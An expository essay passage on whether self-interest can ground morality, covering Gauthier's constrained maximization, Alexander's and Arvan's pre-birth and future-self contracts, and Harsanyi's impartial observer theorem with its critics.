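Peter Danielson, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, tried a more flexible approach in which programs can run each other as well as read each other. If one program does whatever its opponent does and the other does the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both, and they may keep running each other forever. But Danielson managed to write an approximation of a constrained maximizer, which cooperates if the other program would cooperate in return. His program cooperates with copies of itself and with programs that always cooperate, and it defects against programs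 that always defect.

Danielson also wrote a program he calls a reciprocal cooperator. It does as well as the constrained maximizer against copies of itself, against constrained maximizers and against programs that always defect. It does better against programs that always cooperate, because it defects against them and gets 1 where the constrained maximizer gets b. This is awkward for Gauthier, who recommends a disposition because it benefits the agent who has it. If some people are unconditionally trusting, an agent does better by cheating them and dealing honestly with more cautious people.

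### A rational disposition and an irrational act

Unlike a program, which executes its code, Hume's farmer can reconsider on the second day whether to help his neighbor. He already has his harvest and would be better off not helping, so why should he?

Derek Parfit discussed an earlier version of Gauthier's argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He accepted that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition and denied that this makes it rational to act on it. In one of his cases, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short while. He no longer responds to threats, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was perfectly rational. What the man does under its influence is not, and its having been rational to take the drug doesn't change that. (Schwarz's verdict on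 the two transparent boxes was similar.)

Gauthier refuses to separate the two questions. In his view, the correct theory of rational choice is the one an agent does best by accepting. When agents can recognise each other's dispositions, they do best by accepting constrained maximization, which makes it rational for the farmer to help. It also counts in Gauthier's favour that the farmer, unlike the man on the drug, thinks clearly and can explain that people like him get their harvests in and Fooles don't. But that explains why it is good to be such a person, which Parfit never denied.

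According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier thinks he has justified *voluntary* compliance with moral principles from instrumental rationality alone, meaning the kind that consists in getting what one wants. The difficulty is showing that the compliance is voluntary. If the disposition is a mechanism that the farmer installed in himself and can't override, he will help, but no more voluntarily than someone who has given a friend the car keys stays off the road. If he has instead come to prefer keeping agreements, he helps voluntarily, but he has acquired a new goal, and nothing constrains his pursuit of it. Gauthier needs a farmer who could stay in bed, would be better off by his own standards if he did, and is still rational to get up and help.

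Threats make the difficulty worse. A country may be safer if it is disposed to retaliate against a nuclear attack, because others will be afraid to attack it. But if deterrence fails, retaliating will only kill more people. Gauthier at first held that it would still be rational to retaliate, because it had been rational to have the disposition. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he held instead that it is rational to carry out a plan only if the agent is doing better with it than if she had never adopted it. The farmer passes this test, because a day's work and a harvest are better than no harvest, but the country whose threat has failed does not.

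Ann doesn't seem to pass it either. Once the coin has landed tails, she would be $100 better off if she had never been someone who pays. The farmer returns a benefit he received, whereas Ann would be paying for one she only might have received. So even if Gauthier is right about the farmer, it would take much more argument to show that a rich person has a reason to give because they might have been poor.

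By 2013 Gauthier had stopped describing his contract in terms of constrained maximization, though he still thought that a rational agent could settle for less than a direct maximizer would take.

### What the agents agree to

Constrained maximizers keep fair agreements, but often there is no actual agreement to keep. In such cases, Sugden explains, they do their part in whatever they would have agreed to if they could have made binding contracts and had bargained rationally. This hypothetical agreement is like the one before birth, except that the bargainers keep their own identities and advantages.

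Gauthier also limits the occasions for such agreements. He thinks that under perfect competition, people who pursue their own interests already reach a result that can't be improved for anyone without making somebody else worse off. He calls such a market “a morally free zone”, where moral constraints would have no place. He thinks such constraints are needed only where self-interest leaves everyone worse off than necessary.

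Gauthier proposed dividing the gains from cooperation by minimax relative concession, one of several rules in bargaining theory. Each person works out the most she could gain from an agreement that leaves no one else worse off than they would be without one. Her concession is the fraction of that gain that she gives up. The bargainers choose the agreement that makes the largest concession as small as possible.

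Suppose Ann earns $60 a day alone, Ben earns $20 alone, and together they earn $120. For simplicity, count a dollar as a unit of utility for both. Ann could get at most $100, since Ben won't work with her for less than $20, and Ben could get at most $60. Each can therefore hope to gain up to $40. If they settle on $80 for Ann and $40 for Ben, each gives up half of that gain, and under any other division one of them would give up more than half.

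Ann gets twice as much as Ben, even if they work equally hard. If she finds a way to earn $90 alone, only $10 is left to gain from working together, and they will settle on $95 for her and $25 for him. Ben then does the same work for $15 less, because Ann needs him less.

Gauthier couldn't easily avoid this. Ann has a reason to constrain herself only because others would otherwise refuse to deal with her, so she has no reason to give up more than their cooperation is worth to her. If Ben demanded an equal split of $60 each, she would do better to walk away and earn $90. She knows which of the two she is, so she has no reason to bargain as if she might turn out to be Ben.

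Gauthier places one restriction on how Ann may use her strength. He adapts a condition from John Locke's account of property, that nobody may come to the bargain with gains made by worsening somebody else's position. Ann may not, for example, take Ben's tools and then charge him for their return. It is disputed whether strong agents who care only about themselves would accept such a limit on threats before they have agreed to anything.

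People may fail to cooperate even if they all know what the fair shares are. Sugden points out that several joint plans can give people the same shares, and that people who can't talk to each other may each imagine having agreed to a different plan.

The gift would cost the rich person 2 and bring the poor person 10, but both know who is rich. The giver would get nothing in return, so they have nothing to agree on. They could make a deal if the poor person could do work that was worth 3 to the rich person and took effort she valued at 1. The exchange would leave the rich person 1 better off and the poor person 9 better off, and a rich person who was a constrained maximizer would pay even if the work was already done. If the poor person were too ill to work, the rich person would keep the money.

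## Extending the choice to before birth

Alexander's *The Invisible Nation* describes a similar case, in which the weak have nothing to offer the strong. In an imaginary "Economists' Paradise", everyone who could gain by cooperating does so, and everyone keeps their agreements. The Jocks there like bullying and don't fear being bullied, and the Nerds are their victims. If bullying hurts a Nerd more than it pleases a Jock, the Nerds can buy it off, for instance by fixing the Jocks' computers. Gauthier might object to the threat behind this bargain, but like his own bargains, it works because each side has something the other wants. If the Nerds have nothing the Jocks want, the bullying may continue even there.

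Alexander's solution is to ask the Jocks before they know that they are Jocks.

### Toddlers, the unborn and a request for charity

Someone goes to all the two-year-olds, who can't tell yet whether they will grow up to be Jocks or Nerds, and offers them a pact under which the future Jocks will leave the future Nerds alone. (Real two-year-olds are poor moral reasoners, but Alexander assumes such problems away.) Suppose three children in ten will become Nerds, and bullying costs each Nerd 10 units of utility and brings each Jock 2. To a child who knows only this, the pact is worth

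0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6

so she signs. But the biggest child in the nursery may put her own chance of becoming a Nerd at one in ten. To her the pact is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and she refuses. With these payoffs, it attracts only children who think they have more than a one-in-six chance of ending up as Nerds.

Alexander then considers a harder case, in which White children bully Black children. The White toddlers already know which side they are on, so they have no reason to sign. He therefore moves the pact back to the womb, where it is too dark to see skin colour. He notes that treating fetuses as parties to contracts would commit him to being "fanatically pro-life", and he admits the theory has holes. Still, he thinks something like this might yield Rawls's veil of ignorance, at least in principle.

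The toddler doesn't know her own future, just as the eleven people didn't know where they would be standing when the trolley came. The fetus doesn't know its skin colour, which its genes have already settled. Both are already particular individuals who lack some information about themselves, whereas the pre-birth standpoint requires an agent to choose before it is anyone in particular. Alexander would have to go back to before conception to reach that standpoint, and nobody exists then to sign the agreement.

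*The Hour I First Believed*, published four years later, replaces the signature with a prediction. The rich person is in the same position as Ann when Omega asked her for $100, and Alexander suggests that people who would pay in her case might give in this one. He glosses over two serious complications, the poor person's mind-reading and their earlier resolution.

Unlike Omega, the poor person is only human. Let h be the chance that the poor person really would have given to a predicted giver if the positions had been reversed, and let q be the chance of such a person predicting correctly, for givers and keepers alike. If the gift costs 2 and brings 10, and each person had an even chance of being rich, being a giver is the better policy ex ante when

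10 × h × (2q − 1) > 2

If predictions are right 80% of the time, being a giver is worthwhile only if h is above one third. If predictions are no better than guesses, being a giver is never worthwhile.

It is hard to know h, because anyone who knows they are poor has something to gain and nothing to lose by saying that they had resolved to give if rich, whether or not it is true. Someone born poor also had no earlier moment at which to resolve anything. Perhaps the claim is better understood as one about character, that this person would have given if rich. A rich person could have evidence for that, for instance if the poor person shares what little they have. This partly repairs the poor person's half of the story, but the rich person still needs a reason to think that they ever had an even chance of being poor.

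### Arvan's route through the future

In *Rightness as Fairness*, Arvan (2016) starts from an uncertainty that people actually have. He wants to base morality on a principle that almost everyone accepts, and he thinks the only candidate is that people ought to do what best satisfies their own interests.

People sometimes want to know, before they act, what they will want later. Someone buying a house or thinking of cheating in an exam may want to know whether she will regret it, not just the odds that she will. Arvan calls this the problem of possible future selves. Nobody can solve it completely, because people have feelings they can't foresee or control. But some interests are voluntary, meaning a person can choose to have them, and this allows a kind of contract across time. The present self acts only on interests that all her possible future selves could agree to share, and whichever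 of them she becomes then chooses to stand by what she did. Arvan calls this rule the Categorical-Instrumental Imperative, after Immanuel Kant's Categorical Imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could will as universal laws.

Some of an agent's possible future selves are selfish, while others care deeply about strangers or animals. An agreement that all of them can accept must therefore suit a self who cares about any sentient being. Arvan concludes that the agent should choose as if her interests might turn out to be identical to those of any human or animal that can feel.

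He calls this standpoint the Moral Original Position and puts it behind an "Absolute Veil of Ignorance". The chooser knows that she can act on principles she has chosen, but not whose interests she will turn out to share, and she isn't allowed to bet on the likelier ones. She assumes that she will keep to her principles whoever she turns out to be, but not that anyone else will.

Arvan derives four principles from this position. One is against coercion, because Arvan argues that anyone who wants something also has reason not to want anything to stop her from getting it. If Ann wants a scoop of ice cream, she doesn't want anyone to steal it or tell her falsely that there is none left, and she doesn't want the sun to melt it. So a chooser who might have any interests at all will want as little coercion as possible, and Arvan counts natural forces and a person's own mistakes as coercion. Such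 a chooser will also want beings to get help if they want it and can't best reach their goals alone.

These two principles can conflict, since a tax forces some people to help others, and both can burden a self who turns out to be selfish. The third principle is therefore that everyone affected should settle these conflicts and burdens by negotiating with equal bargaining power, and that people should represent the interests of animals. The fourth is to develop the character needed to follow the other three. Roughly, an action is right if it conforms to an agreement that people with these aims have reached fairly, or would reach if they could negotiate.

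This is a great deal of morality to get from the wish to know whether one will regret buying a house.

### From future selves to other people

In the 2016 book, Arvan uses infinite sums to defend the ban on betting. He says cheating has infinitely many possible good outcomes and infinitely many possible bad ones, and these sum to zero, so betting on it can't be rational. Acting on the shared agreement, he argues, satisfies infinitely many possible selves, so its expected value is infinite.

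In a review of the book, also titled *Rightness as Fairness*, Dees replies that infinity minus infinity is undefined. Also, the probabilities of all the lives a person might lead can't add up to more than 1, so the expected value of an action can't be greater than the value of the best of those lives, which is finite. Suppose cheating has a 95% chance of gaining Ann 10 and a 5% chance of losing her 100. Its expected value is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, and this stays the same if we divide the 5% among a million ways of getting caught.

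The revised theory in *Derivation of Morality from Prudence* doesn't rely on infinities. Arvan argues there that a prudent person tries to minimize her greatest possible regret. If Ann cheats and gets caught, she will regret losing 100. If she stays honest when she would have got away with cheating, she will regret missing out on 10. So she stays honest, however unlikely she is to get caught. The same rule might require a witness to lie if a gang will kill her for telling the truth, but Arvan thinks prudent people learn from experience that immorality generally risks greater regrets. He points to criminals in prison, unfaithful spouses whose marriages end, and dictators who are overthrown.

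He admits he has no proof of this. Some dictators may never suffer for their crimes, and many people get away with never returning favours. He now says that how far morality is rational for different people is an empirical question, and that it may not be rational for some.

This is more believable than the earlier version, but it has much less to offer a rich person who is already safe.

The premise that takes Arvan from Ann's own future to other people is that, because she might come to care about Ben, she should choose as if his interests might be hers. Dees rejects it. In any negotiation between his present and future selves, he says, he knows that he will still be there, whatever else those selves care about. The bare possibility of coming to care about others doesn't make their interests equal to his own. He will never be a black woman, for example, so prudence gives him no reason to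 act as if he might be. He accepts that fairness matters, but he thinks Arvan has slipped it in from outside. (He also notes that Arvan takes it for granted that people should care about their future selves, which Parfit had questioned.)

Suppose there is a 5% chance that Ann will come to care about Ben half as much as she cares about herself. A gift that brings Ben 10 is then worth 0.05 × ½ × 10 = 0.25 to her, and she loses 2 by giving it. When she had an even chance of being either of them, the same gift to the poor one was worth 5 to her. Arvan can remove this difference only by forbidding her to weigh her possible selves by their probability.

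That ban creates its own problem, because it also lets in the possible Ann who comes to hate Ben and wants to ruin him. Arvan would presumably answer that the selves should, as far as they can, choose interests that don't conflict, so this Ann should give up her hatred. But it would be just as consistent for a compassionate Ann to give up her compassion, and for all the possible Anns to agree to care only about Ann. People can't simply switch off compassion, but that is also true of hatred.

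Arvan has since changed the premise. In his 2016 account, Ann's interests could turn out to be identical to those of any sentient being. In *Derivation of Morality from Prudence*, they could fall anywhere between complete selfishness and complete altruism, and the agreement is a compromise between her possible selves along that range. She may later feel guilty if she gives too little, or resentful if she gives too much. This is plausible, but such a compromise needn't be impartial. Nearly all of Ann's possible selves care about Ann, and far fewer care about Ben, so we should expect the compromise to favour her.

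He also argues that unfairness tends to backfire. A parent who always overrules the other parent on raising their child may face years of resentment, and oppressed groups may eventually retaliate. A politician who bans gay marriage may discover that his own child is gay. The last example is a good one because people can be wrong about whom they will care about. But the threat of retaliation gives Ann a reason to be fair only to those who can retaliate, and Gauthier's argument already covered them. It gives her no reason to help the poor person who was too ill to work.

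The principle of fair negotiation has a related difficulty. Dees asks what equal bargaining power would mean in a negotiation over world poverty. If wealth determines bargaining power, the rich will keep what they have. If the question goes to a majority vote, the poor will demand a great deal. Choosing between these methods already requires a view about equality. Arvan concedes the point and proposes to settle such disputes with further original positions, for the whole world and for individual societies. This may help people who already accept his step from future selves to other people, but it can't support the step itself.

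In *Review of Rightness as Fairness, by Marcus Arvan*, Jaquet is willing to grant the argument up to the Moral Original Position, but sees nothing moral about that position. At best, he thinks, Arvan has shown that people have non-moral reasons to do what is generally considered good. Arvan replies that the position is moral because it makes the chooser care impartially about all sentient beings. Even if that is right, Arvan still has to show that prudence leads to the position.

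### Was anyone there to be uncertain?

Ann doesn't know what she will care about in ten years. But she has never been uncertain whether she would turn out to be a hen, or whether she would be Ann or Ben. She did not exist before her conception, so there was nobody to be uncertain or to choose a policy.

It may also be impossible for Ann to have been anyone else. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* that a person could not have had different origins. Queen Elizabeth II could have led a very different life, but a child of different parents, however similar, would not have been her. If Kripke is right, Ann can truly say "I might have been born poor" if she means that her parents might have lost their money before she was born, but not if she means that she might have been Ben.

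The objection weakens the case for giving to the poor the least, and the case for taking animals into account the most. In Alexander's story, God decides which of two people will be rich, and each could have had the other's money while remaining the same person. It is much harder to see how Ann could have had different ancestors, and on Kripke's view she couldn't have been a hen.

Still, a person can be uncertain who she is even if she couldn't have been anyone else. Suppose Ann and another woman wake up in hospital after an accident, and neither remembers her name. They learn that one of them is rich and the other is poor. Ann might reasonably put her chance of being the rich one at one half, and agree to share the money, although she was Ann all along. Kripke's view is compatible with this. The pre-birth version is different because no one exists yet to be uncertain.

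It is also unclear what a chooser with no history or character would want. Someone who grew up believing that slaves should obey their masters might imagine the unborn endorsing slavery, each willing to accept whatever place they were given. The usual remedy is to have the chooser adopt the preferences of each person she might become, including the slave, who presumably doesn't want to be one, but even then nobody ever actually made the choice.

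One reply is that nobody needs to have made the choice before birth, because the pre-birth standpoint is only a way of evaluating policies. A policy of giving can have a higher average payoff across the two positions even if nobody ever existed outside those positions. An updateless agent likewise judges its policy by the odds before the toss, even though it knows how the coin landed.

This works better for some versions of the gift than for others. If the calculation compares a world where Ann is rich with one where she is poor, both payoffs are hers, as they were in Omega's game. An updateless Ann who gives the two worlds equal weight then has a selfish reason to give, as long as Ben's giving depends on hers. But if the calculation averages Ann's life with Ben's, one of the payoffs is Ben's welfare. Describing it as the welfare of someone she might have been doesn't make a selfish Ann care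 about it. Averaging the two lives can help people who already want to be fair work out what fairness requires, but it doesn't give anyone a selfish reason to be fair.

Another reply tries to show that the uncertainty is real. Closed individualism, the ordinary view, holds that each person is a separate subject with their own experiences. Open individualism holds that there is, in some sense, only one subject, who is everyone. *An analysis of decision-making under uncertainty about personal identity* argues that we can't tell from experience which view is true, so even a selfish person has to allow that other people's suffering may be her own. The essay carries little authority, since its author describes it as speculative and LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against work that relies heavily on AI.

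If Ann gives open individualism a probability of c, giving up 2 units so that Ben gains 10 is worthwhile for her when 10c > 2, which means c must be above 20%. Few people would go that high. But if giving up 2 units would spare Ben a loss of 1,000, any probability above 0.2% would be enough. This fits the essay's conclusion that self-interested people may mostly go on looking after themselves but should avoid extreme exploitation.

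Even if experience can't rule out open individualism, it is hard to derive any particular probability from that. Someone who thinks the view is confused might give it one chance in a billion, and nothing in her experience would show that she was wrong. And if the argument did work, Ann wouldn't need to imagine a choice before birth, because she would have a selfish reason to give now, even knowing that she is rich.

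### Who one might have been

Even if we allow the choice before birth, the chooser still needs a reference class, which is the list of beings she might turn out to be, and a prior, which is the probability she assigns to being each of them. Different reference classes or priors can lead to opposite policies.

Imagine a world of 10 people and 30 hens, where keeping the hens in cages brings each person 3 units of utility and costs each hen 4. A chooser who might be any of the people expects to gain 3 from the cages, so she allows them. A chooser who might equally be any of the people or the hens expects

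(10 × 3 − 30 × 4) / 40 = −2.25

and bans them. If she thinks she is less than a quarter as likely to be a given hen as a given person, she allows them again. But how likely was she to be a hen? No fact about hens seems to settle this, and in practice the answer will probably depend on how much the person doing the calculation thinks hens matter.

The same problem arises with people who may never exist. Suppose one policy leads to 10 people with 8 units of utility each, and another to 20 people with 5 each. A chooser who is certain to be born prefers the smaller population, because she expects 8 instead of 5. Now suppose she is one of 20 candidates for birth, and not being born counts as 0. Then she prefers the larger population, because she expects 5 from it and ½ × 8 = 4 from the smaller one.

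If she might be any possible agent, there is no population to count. One possible agent wants only to make paperclips, and another wants only to destroy them. If every goal has an opposite that is equally likely, the goals cancel out and she has no reason to prefer any policy. She needs to weight them unequally. *The Hour I First Believed* draws on a theory in which every mathematically possible universe exists, but simpler ones exist "more". She could weight agents the same way, though it's hard to see why an agent's interests should count for more because its universe has simpler laws.

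Arvan avoids choosing a prior by forbidding bets behind his veil. But a chooser who can't use probabilities has trouble deciding how much harm to hens would outweigh a benefit to people. So he sets all costs aside in his principles against coercion and for assistance, and leaves the costs to negotiation. In the revised theory he lets the negotiators use probabilities, so they still have to decide how to weigh the hens.

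Alexander's own example, in *The Invisible Nation*, is a fetus that knows it is human but knows nothing about the world outside. Someone tells it that Lizardmen might rule that world and keep a small population of human slaves. If they do, they will torture every human who did not promise in the womb to spend all their time and energy trying to create Lizardmen if born into a world without them.

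Suppose that keeping the promise costs 100 units of utility and the torture costs 1,000,000. If p is the probability that Lizardmen rule the world, the fetus should promise when

p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 100

which means whenever p is above about one in 10,000. A fetus that knows nothing about the world may have no good reason to put p any lower. So everyone promises, and in a world that has never contained a Lizardman, people devote their lives to making some. They are in the same position as Ann when she pays Omega after tails.

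The fetus could consider that rival rulers might torture everyone who *did* promise. If these rulers are just as likely and just as cruel, the two threats cancel out, but the fetus has no particular reason to think they are. It could also bind itself to ignore threats, like the agent that refused to pay the researcher with the virus. That would remove the motive of any Lizardmen who torture people only to extract promises, but it wouldn't stop those who would torture them regardless.

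The simplest solution is to tell the fetus that there are no Lizardmen. Rawls allows his parties to know general facts about the world, which makes sense if the veil is meant to ensure fairness, because knowing that Lizardmen don't exist doesn't help anyone favour themselves. But a fetus that only wants the best prospects ex ante can't appeal to fairness to decide which facts to use. If it sets aside the news that there are no Lizardmen, it is doing what an updateless Ann does when she sets aside the news that the coin landed tails.

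## Harsanyi's impartial observer

In the version of the choice before birth that economists have studied most, the chooser has a 1/n chance of being each of the n people in a society. John Harsanyi argued that if she is rational in the ordinary sense of decision theory, she will rank societies by their members' average utility, which would make her a utilitarian.

The economist William Vickrey had a similar idea in 1945. According to *Extending the Original Position* (Hammond 2013), he later described it as the choice of someone thinking of moving to a society, with an equal chance of landing in each member's circumstances. Harsanyi arrived at the idea independently in his first publication, in 1953, and developed it in a 1955 paper and a 1977 book. Earlier utilitarians had said little about why one should add up people's welfare. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad effects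 of an act on everyone, but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt by Bentham to justify summing. By the 1950s many economists had given up on adding up welfare because they doubted that anyone could measure and compare it well enough. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, begins from these doubts.

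Vickrey's immigrant takes on another person's income, education and marital status but keeps her own tastes, whereas Harsanyi's observer takes on that person's tastes too. In one of Hammond's examples, someone has to decide whether a cricket lover and a baseball lover should watch cricket or baseball together. A cricket-loving immigrant would choose cricket, because she expects to enjoy it whichever of the two people she becomes. Harsanyi's observer has to allow for the chance that she will become the baseball lover and find cricket boring.

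### Where the average comes from

So far in this report, "utility" has meant how much an outcome is worth to someone. Harsanyi's proof needs a narrower definition, based on what people choose when they face risk.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses fruit to explain how utilities are assigned. Suppose Ann likes bananas most, then apples, then coconuts, and we assign a banana a utility of 1 and a coconut a utility of 0. If Ann is indifferent between an apple for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, then an apple has a utility of 0.6 for her. Economists call these numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

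The method works for anyone who obeys four axioms:

- She can compare any two prospects.
- If she ranks one prospect at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, she ranks the first at least as high as the third.
- If she prefers one prospect to another, mixing the same chance of some third prospect into both does not change her preference.
- No outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.

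Such a person ranks prospects by their expected utility.

The observer obeys these axioms too, and Harsanyi adds two premises about her. The first, the principle of acceptance, is that on the assumption that she will be Ann, she ranks prospects exactly as Ann does. (He first mentioned this principle in a footnote in 1955 and stated it precisely only in 1977.) The second is that one prospect is morally at least as good as another if and only if she would rank it at least as high when she has an equal chance of being anyone.

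Now suppose a society gives Ann an apple and Ben a strawberry. The observer has a utility scale of her own, on which being Ann with a banana is worth 0.9, say, and being Ann with a coconut 0.1. Ann is indifferent between the apple and her gamble. By acceptance, the observer is also indifferent between them when she imagines being Ann, so being Ann with an apple is worth

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

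to her. If the same method gives 0.60 for being Ben with a strawberry, an equal chance of being either is worth ½ × 0.58 + ½ × 0.60 = 0.59. For n people, the value of a society is

V = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

where each U is one person's own utility, stretched and shifted to fit the observer's scale. As long as the number of people stays the same, the society with the highest average also has the highest total.

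The observer treats the members of a society as possible outcomes of a lottery. Because an expected utility is a sum over possible outcomes, calculating it adds one person's good to another's, even though none of the premises was about adding people's good together.

### Averaging utility and averaging welfare

Suppose we can measure welfare (how well someone's life goes) independently of what people choose under risk. Society A gives its three members 10 units of welfare each, and society B gives them 30, 12 and 3. One observer's utility equals welfare, w, while another's equals −1/w, which rises more and more slowly as welfare increases.

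| Society | Welfare of the three members | Average of w | Average of −1/w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | −0.10 |
| B | 30, 12, 3 | 15 | −0.15 |

The first observer chooses B and the second chooses A. The second is cautious, so an even chance of 5 or 20 units of welfare is worth no more to her than 8 units for certain, although it averages 12.5. Both observers obey all the axioms and maximize average utility, but only the first maximizes average *welfare*, as a utilitarian would. The second resembles a prioritarian, who thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

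The economist Amartya Sen raised this objection in the 1970s, and John Weymark developed it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). They argue that Harsanyi's theorem averages numbers that represent choices under risk, and that he gives no reason to think these numbers measure welfare. John Roemer states the conclusion in the title of his chapter *Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Is Not a Utilitarian* (2008). In a passage Greaves quotes, Roemer accuses Harsanyi of confusing a mathematical sum with a substantive moral view.

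The objection is correct, but the theorem still shows that how much inequality a society should tolerate depends on how much risk its members would accept in their own lives. By the principle of acceptance, the second observer takes on Ann's attitude to risk when she imagines being Ann, so her utility can be −1/w only if Ann and the others are themselves that cautious about their own welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make the same connection for utilitarianism, which follows if people should be neutral about risks to their welfare.

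Risk neutrality about welfare would mean that it is just as good for Ann to stake all her welfare on a fair double-or-nothing bet as to keep what she has. This is hard to believe. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk argue for it indirectly. If it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, the theorem requires everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and neutrality seems the least arbitrary choice. But someone who thinks a little caution is reasonable could propose that everyone be a little cautious.

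Greaves has a better defence. She asks what it means to say that someone with 30 units of welfare has three times as much as someone with 10. She compares this to the size of boxes. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by trying to get them through a door, but "twice the size" could mean twice the height, twice the volume or twice the area of a side. She thinks "well-being" was similarly vague before decision theory, and that Harsanyi picked one reasonable way to make it precise. On her view, he had no other definite quantity to confuse with utility, so the Sen-Weymark critique is "a semantic storm in a teacup".

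Other ways of putting numbers on welfare make their own assumptions. Health economists ask how many years in a poor state of health are as good as one year in a good state. If the answer is four, a year in the poor state counts as a quarter of a good one. This assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years. Other methods count the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice, which assumes that only pleasure matters.

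If Greaves is right, Harsanyi can call his observer a utilitarian, but she chooses the same society either way. If people are as cautious about risk as −1/w implies, then −1/w is their welfare on Harsanyi's measure, so A has the higher average and the observer picks it. To decide how much inequality to accept using the theorem, one still has to find out how people feel about risk.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

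The derivation used 0.9 for the observer's value of being Ann with a banana and 0.1 for being Ann with a coconut. Ann's own choices can't determine these numbers, because those choices fix her utilities only up to an arbitrary zero and unit, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Suppose one policy gives Ann a utility of 6 and Ben 3, and another gives Ann 4 and Ben 6. The totals are 9 and 10, so the second policy wins. Doubling all of Ann's utilities doesn't change which choices under risk they describe, but the totals become 15 and 14, so the first policy wins. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik raised this difficulty in 1968. Hammond points out that by scaling down everyone else's utilities far enough, we could make any one person a dictator whose preferences decide which policy wins.

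Harsanyi had already argued in 1955 that a rational person has to act as if she could compare different people's interests. We treat some hypotheses as more probable than others even when the evidence doesn't fix the probabilities, because otherwise we couldn't act. In the same way, someone who has to decide between Ann's interests and Ben's will give them some relative weight, whatever she thinks about the theory. This seems right, and it applies to anyone who makes decisions for other people.

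Hammond shows how to find those weights. We let the observer choose between different chances of being each person, not just consider equal ones. For example, we ask whether she would accept a slightly smaller chance of being Ann with an apple in exchange for a slightly larger chance of being Ben with a strawberry. With enough such answers, we can work out her rate of exchange between Ann's utility and Ben's, just as we worked out the value of an apple to Ann from her choices among gambles.

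That gives the rate of exchange for one observer. Another may obey every axiom and still prefer being Ben to being Ann in circumstances where the first prefers the reverse. According to *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2010), Harsanyi conceded that his axioms don't force observers to agree, but believed that observers who knew enough about people's psychology, biology and culture would agree.

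The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm hoped to show that impartial observers must agree. If Ann loves cricket because of how she grew up, we can include her upbringing in the description of what it is to be Ann. Kolm thinks that if we do the same for every other cause of people's tastes, everyone will rank the resulting descriptions alike. The philosopher John Broome objected that a cause of someone's preferences is not an object of them. Ann's upbringing may explain why she prefers being herself to being Ben, and Ben's may explain why he prefers being himself, but explaining their preferences doesn't make them agree. Hammond thinks an upbringing could be both a cause and an object of preference, but he says explicitly that he hasn't shown everyone would share the same ranking.

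Two rational and perfectly impartial observers with the same facts can still disagree about which of two societies is better, because they may compare the lives in them differently. An argument that intelligent agents would converge on one policy from behind the veil therefore also needs a reason to think they would compare lives in the same way.

### A kidney and a coin

The economist Peter Diamond made a different objection in 1967. Suppose Ann and Ben both need the same kidney, and each has a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it. The hospital can give the kidney to Ann or toss a coin to decide who gets it.

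| | Expected utility of being Ann | Expected utility of being Ben | The observer's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hospital gives it to Ann | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| The hospital tosses a coin | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Harsanyi's observer doesn't care which the hospital does, because she has a 50% chance of getting the kidney either way. Diamond thought a fair-minded person could prefer the coin flip, since it gives Ben a chance too.

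In 1975 Harsanyi replied that even if randomizing did promote fairness, which he doubted, a coin toss would be superfluous because the "great lottery of (pre-)life" has already given everyone an equal chance of being Ann. This is not very convincing, because the observer's lottery is imaginary. If Ben could never have been born as anyone else, he hasn't had that chance yet.

Broome's reply on Harsanyi's behalf is much better. He includes the way the hospital made its choice in the description of each outcome. Suppose it is bad for Ben to be passed over without a chance, and that this lowers his utility by 0.1. Giving the kidney to Ann is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−0.1) = 0.45 to the observer, while the coin is still worth 0.5. She therefore prefers the coin, and the example no longer counts against the theorem. This seems right when people mind how they are treated. But if Ben never finds out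 how the hospital decided, someone has to judge whether he suffered a harm he didn't notice, and how large it was, and neither answer follows from the theorem.

Grant and colleagues change the axioms instead. They distinguish "accidents of birth", the imaginary lottery that decides whom the observer will be, from "life chances", the real lotteries that Ann and Ben face. Harsanyi's third axiom, about mixing in the same chance of something else, covers both kinds of lottery and any mixture of them. Grant and colleagues apply it more narrowly. The observer has to obey it for accidents of birth, and each person has to obey it for their own life chances. They keep the principle of acceptance, and assume that whenever somebody prefers one option to another, somebody else has the opposite preference. They then prove that the value of a society is

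V = (φ₁(U₁) + φ₂(U₂) + … + φₙ(Uₙ)) / n

where each U is now a person's expected utility and each φ is some increasing function, which may differ from person to person.

If φ is the square root for both Ann and Ben, giving Ann the kidney is worth (√1 + √0)/2 = 0.5 and tossing the coin is worth √½, or about 0.71, so this observer prefers to toss. Grant and colleagues prove that an observer prefers life chances to accidents of birth exactly when every φ is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper as utility rises. If she is indifferent between the two kinds of lottery, every φ is a straight line and her rule reduces to Harsanyi's average.

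Their theorem also allows for people with different attitudes to risk. Suppose Ann and Ben might each get all, part or none of a sum of money, and the observer thinks that any given share is as good for one of them as for the other. To Ann, an even chance of everything or nothing is worth half the money for certain, but to Ben it is worth only a third. The observer should then prefer to face the gamble as Ann. Harsanyi's observer can't combine this preference with the view that equal shares are equally good for both. She has to infer from Ben's caution that half the money does more for him than for Ann. This may be true, for instance if a third of the money would pay off Ben's debts and he has little use for the rest. But Harsanyi's utilities would be the same if Ben just hated gambling, and then his caution would be no sign that he gets more out of the money.

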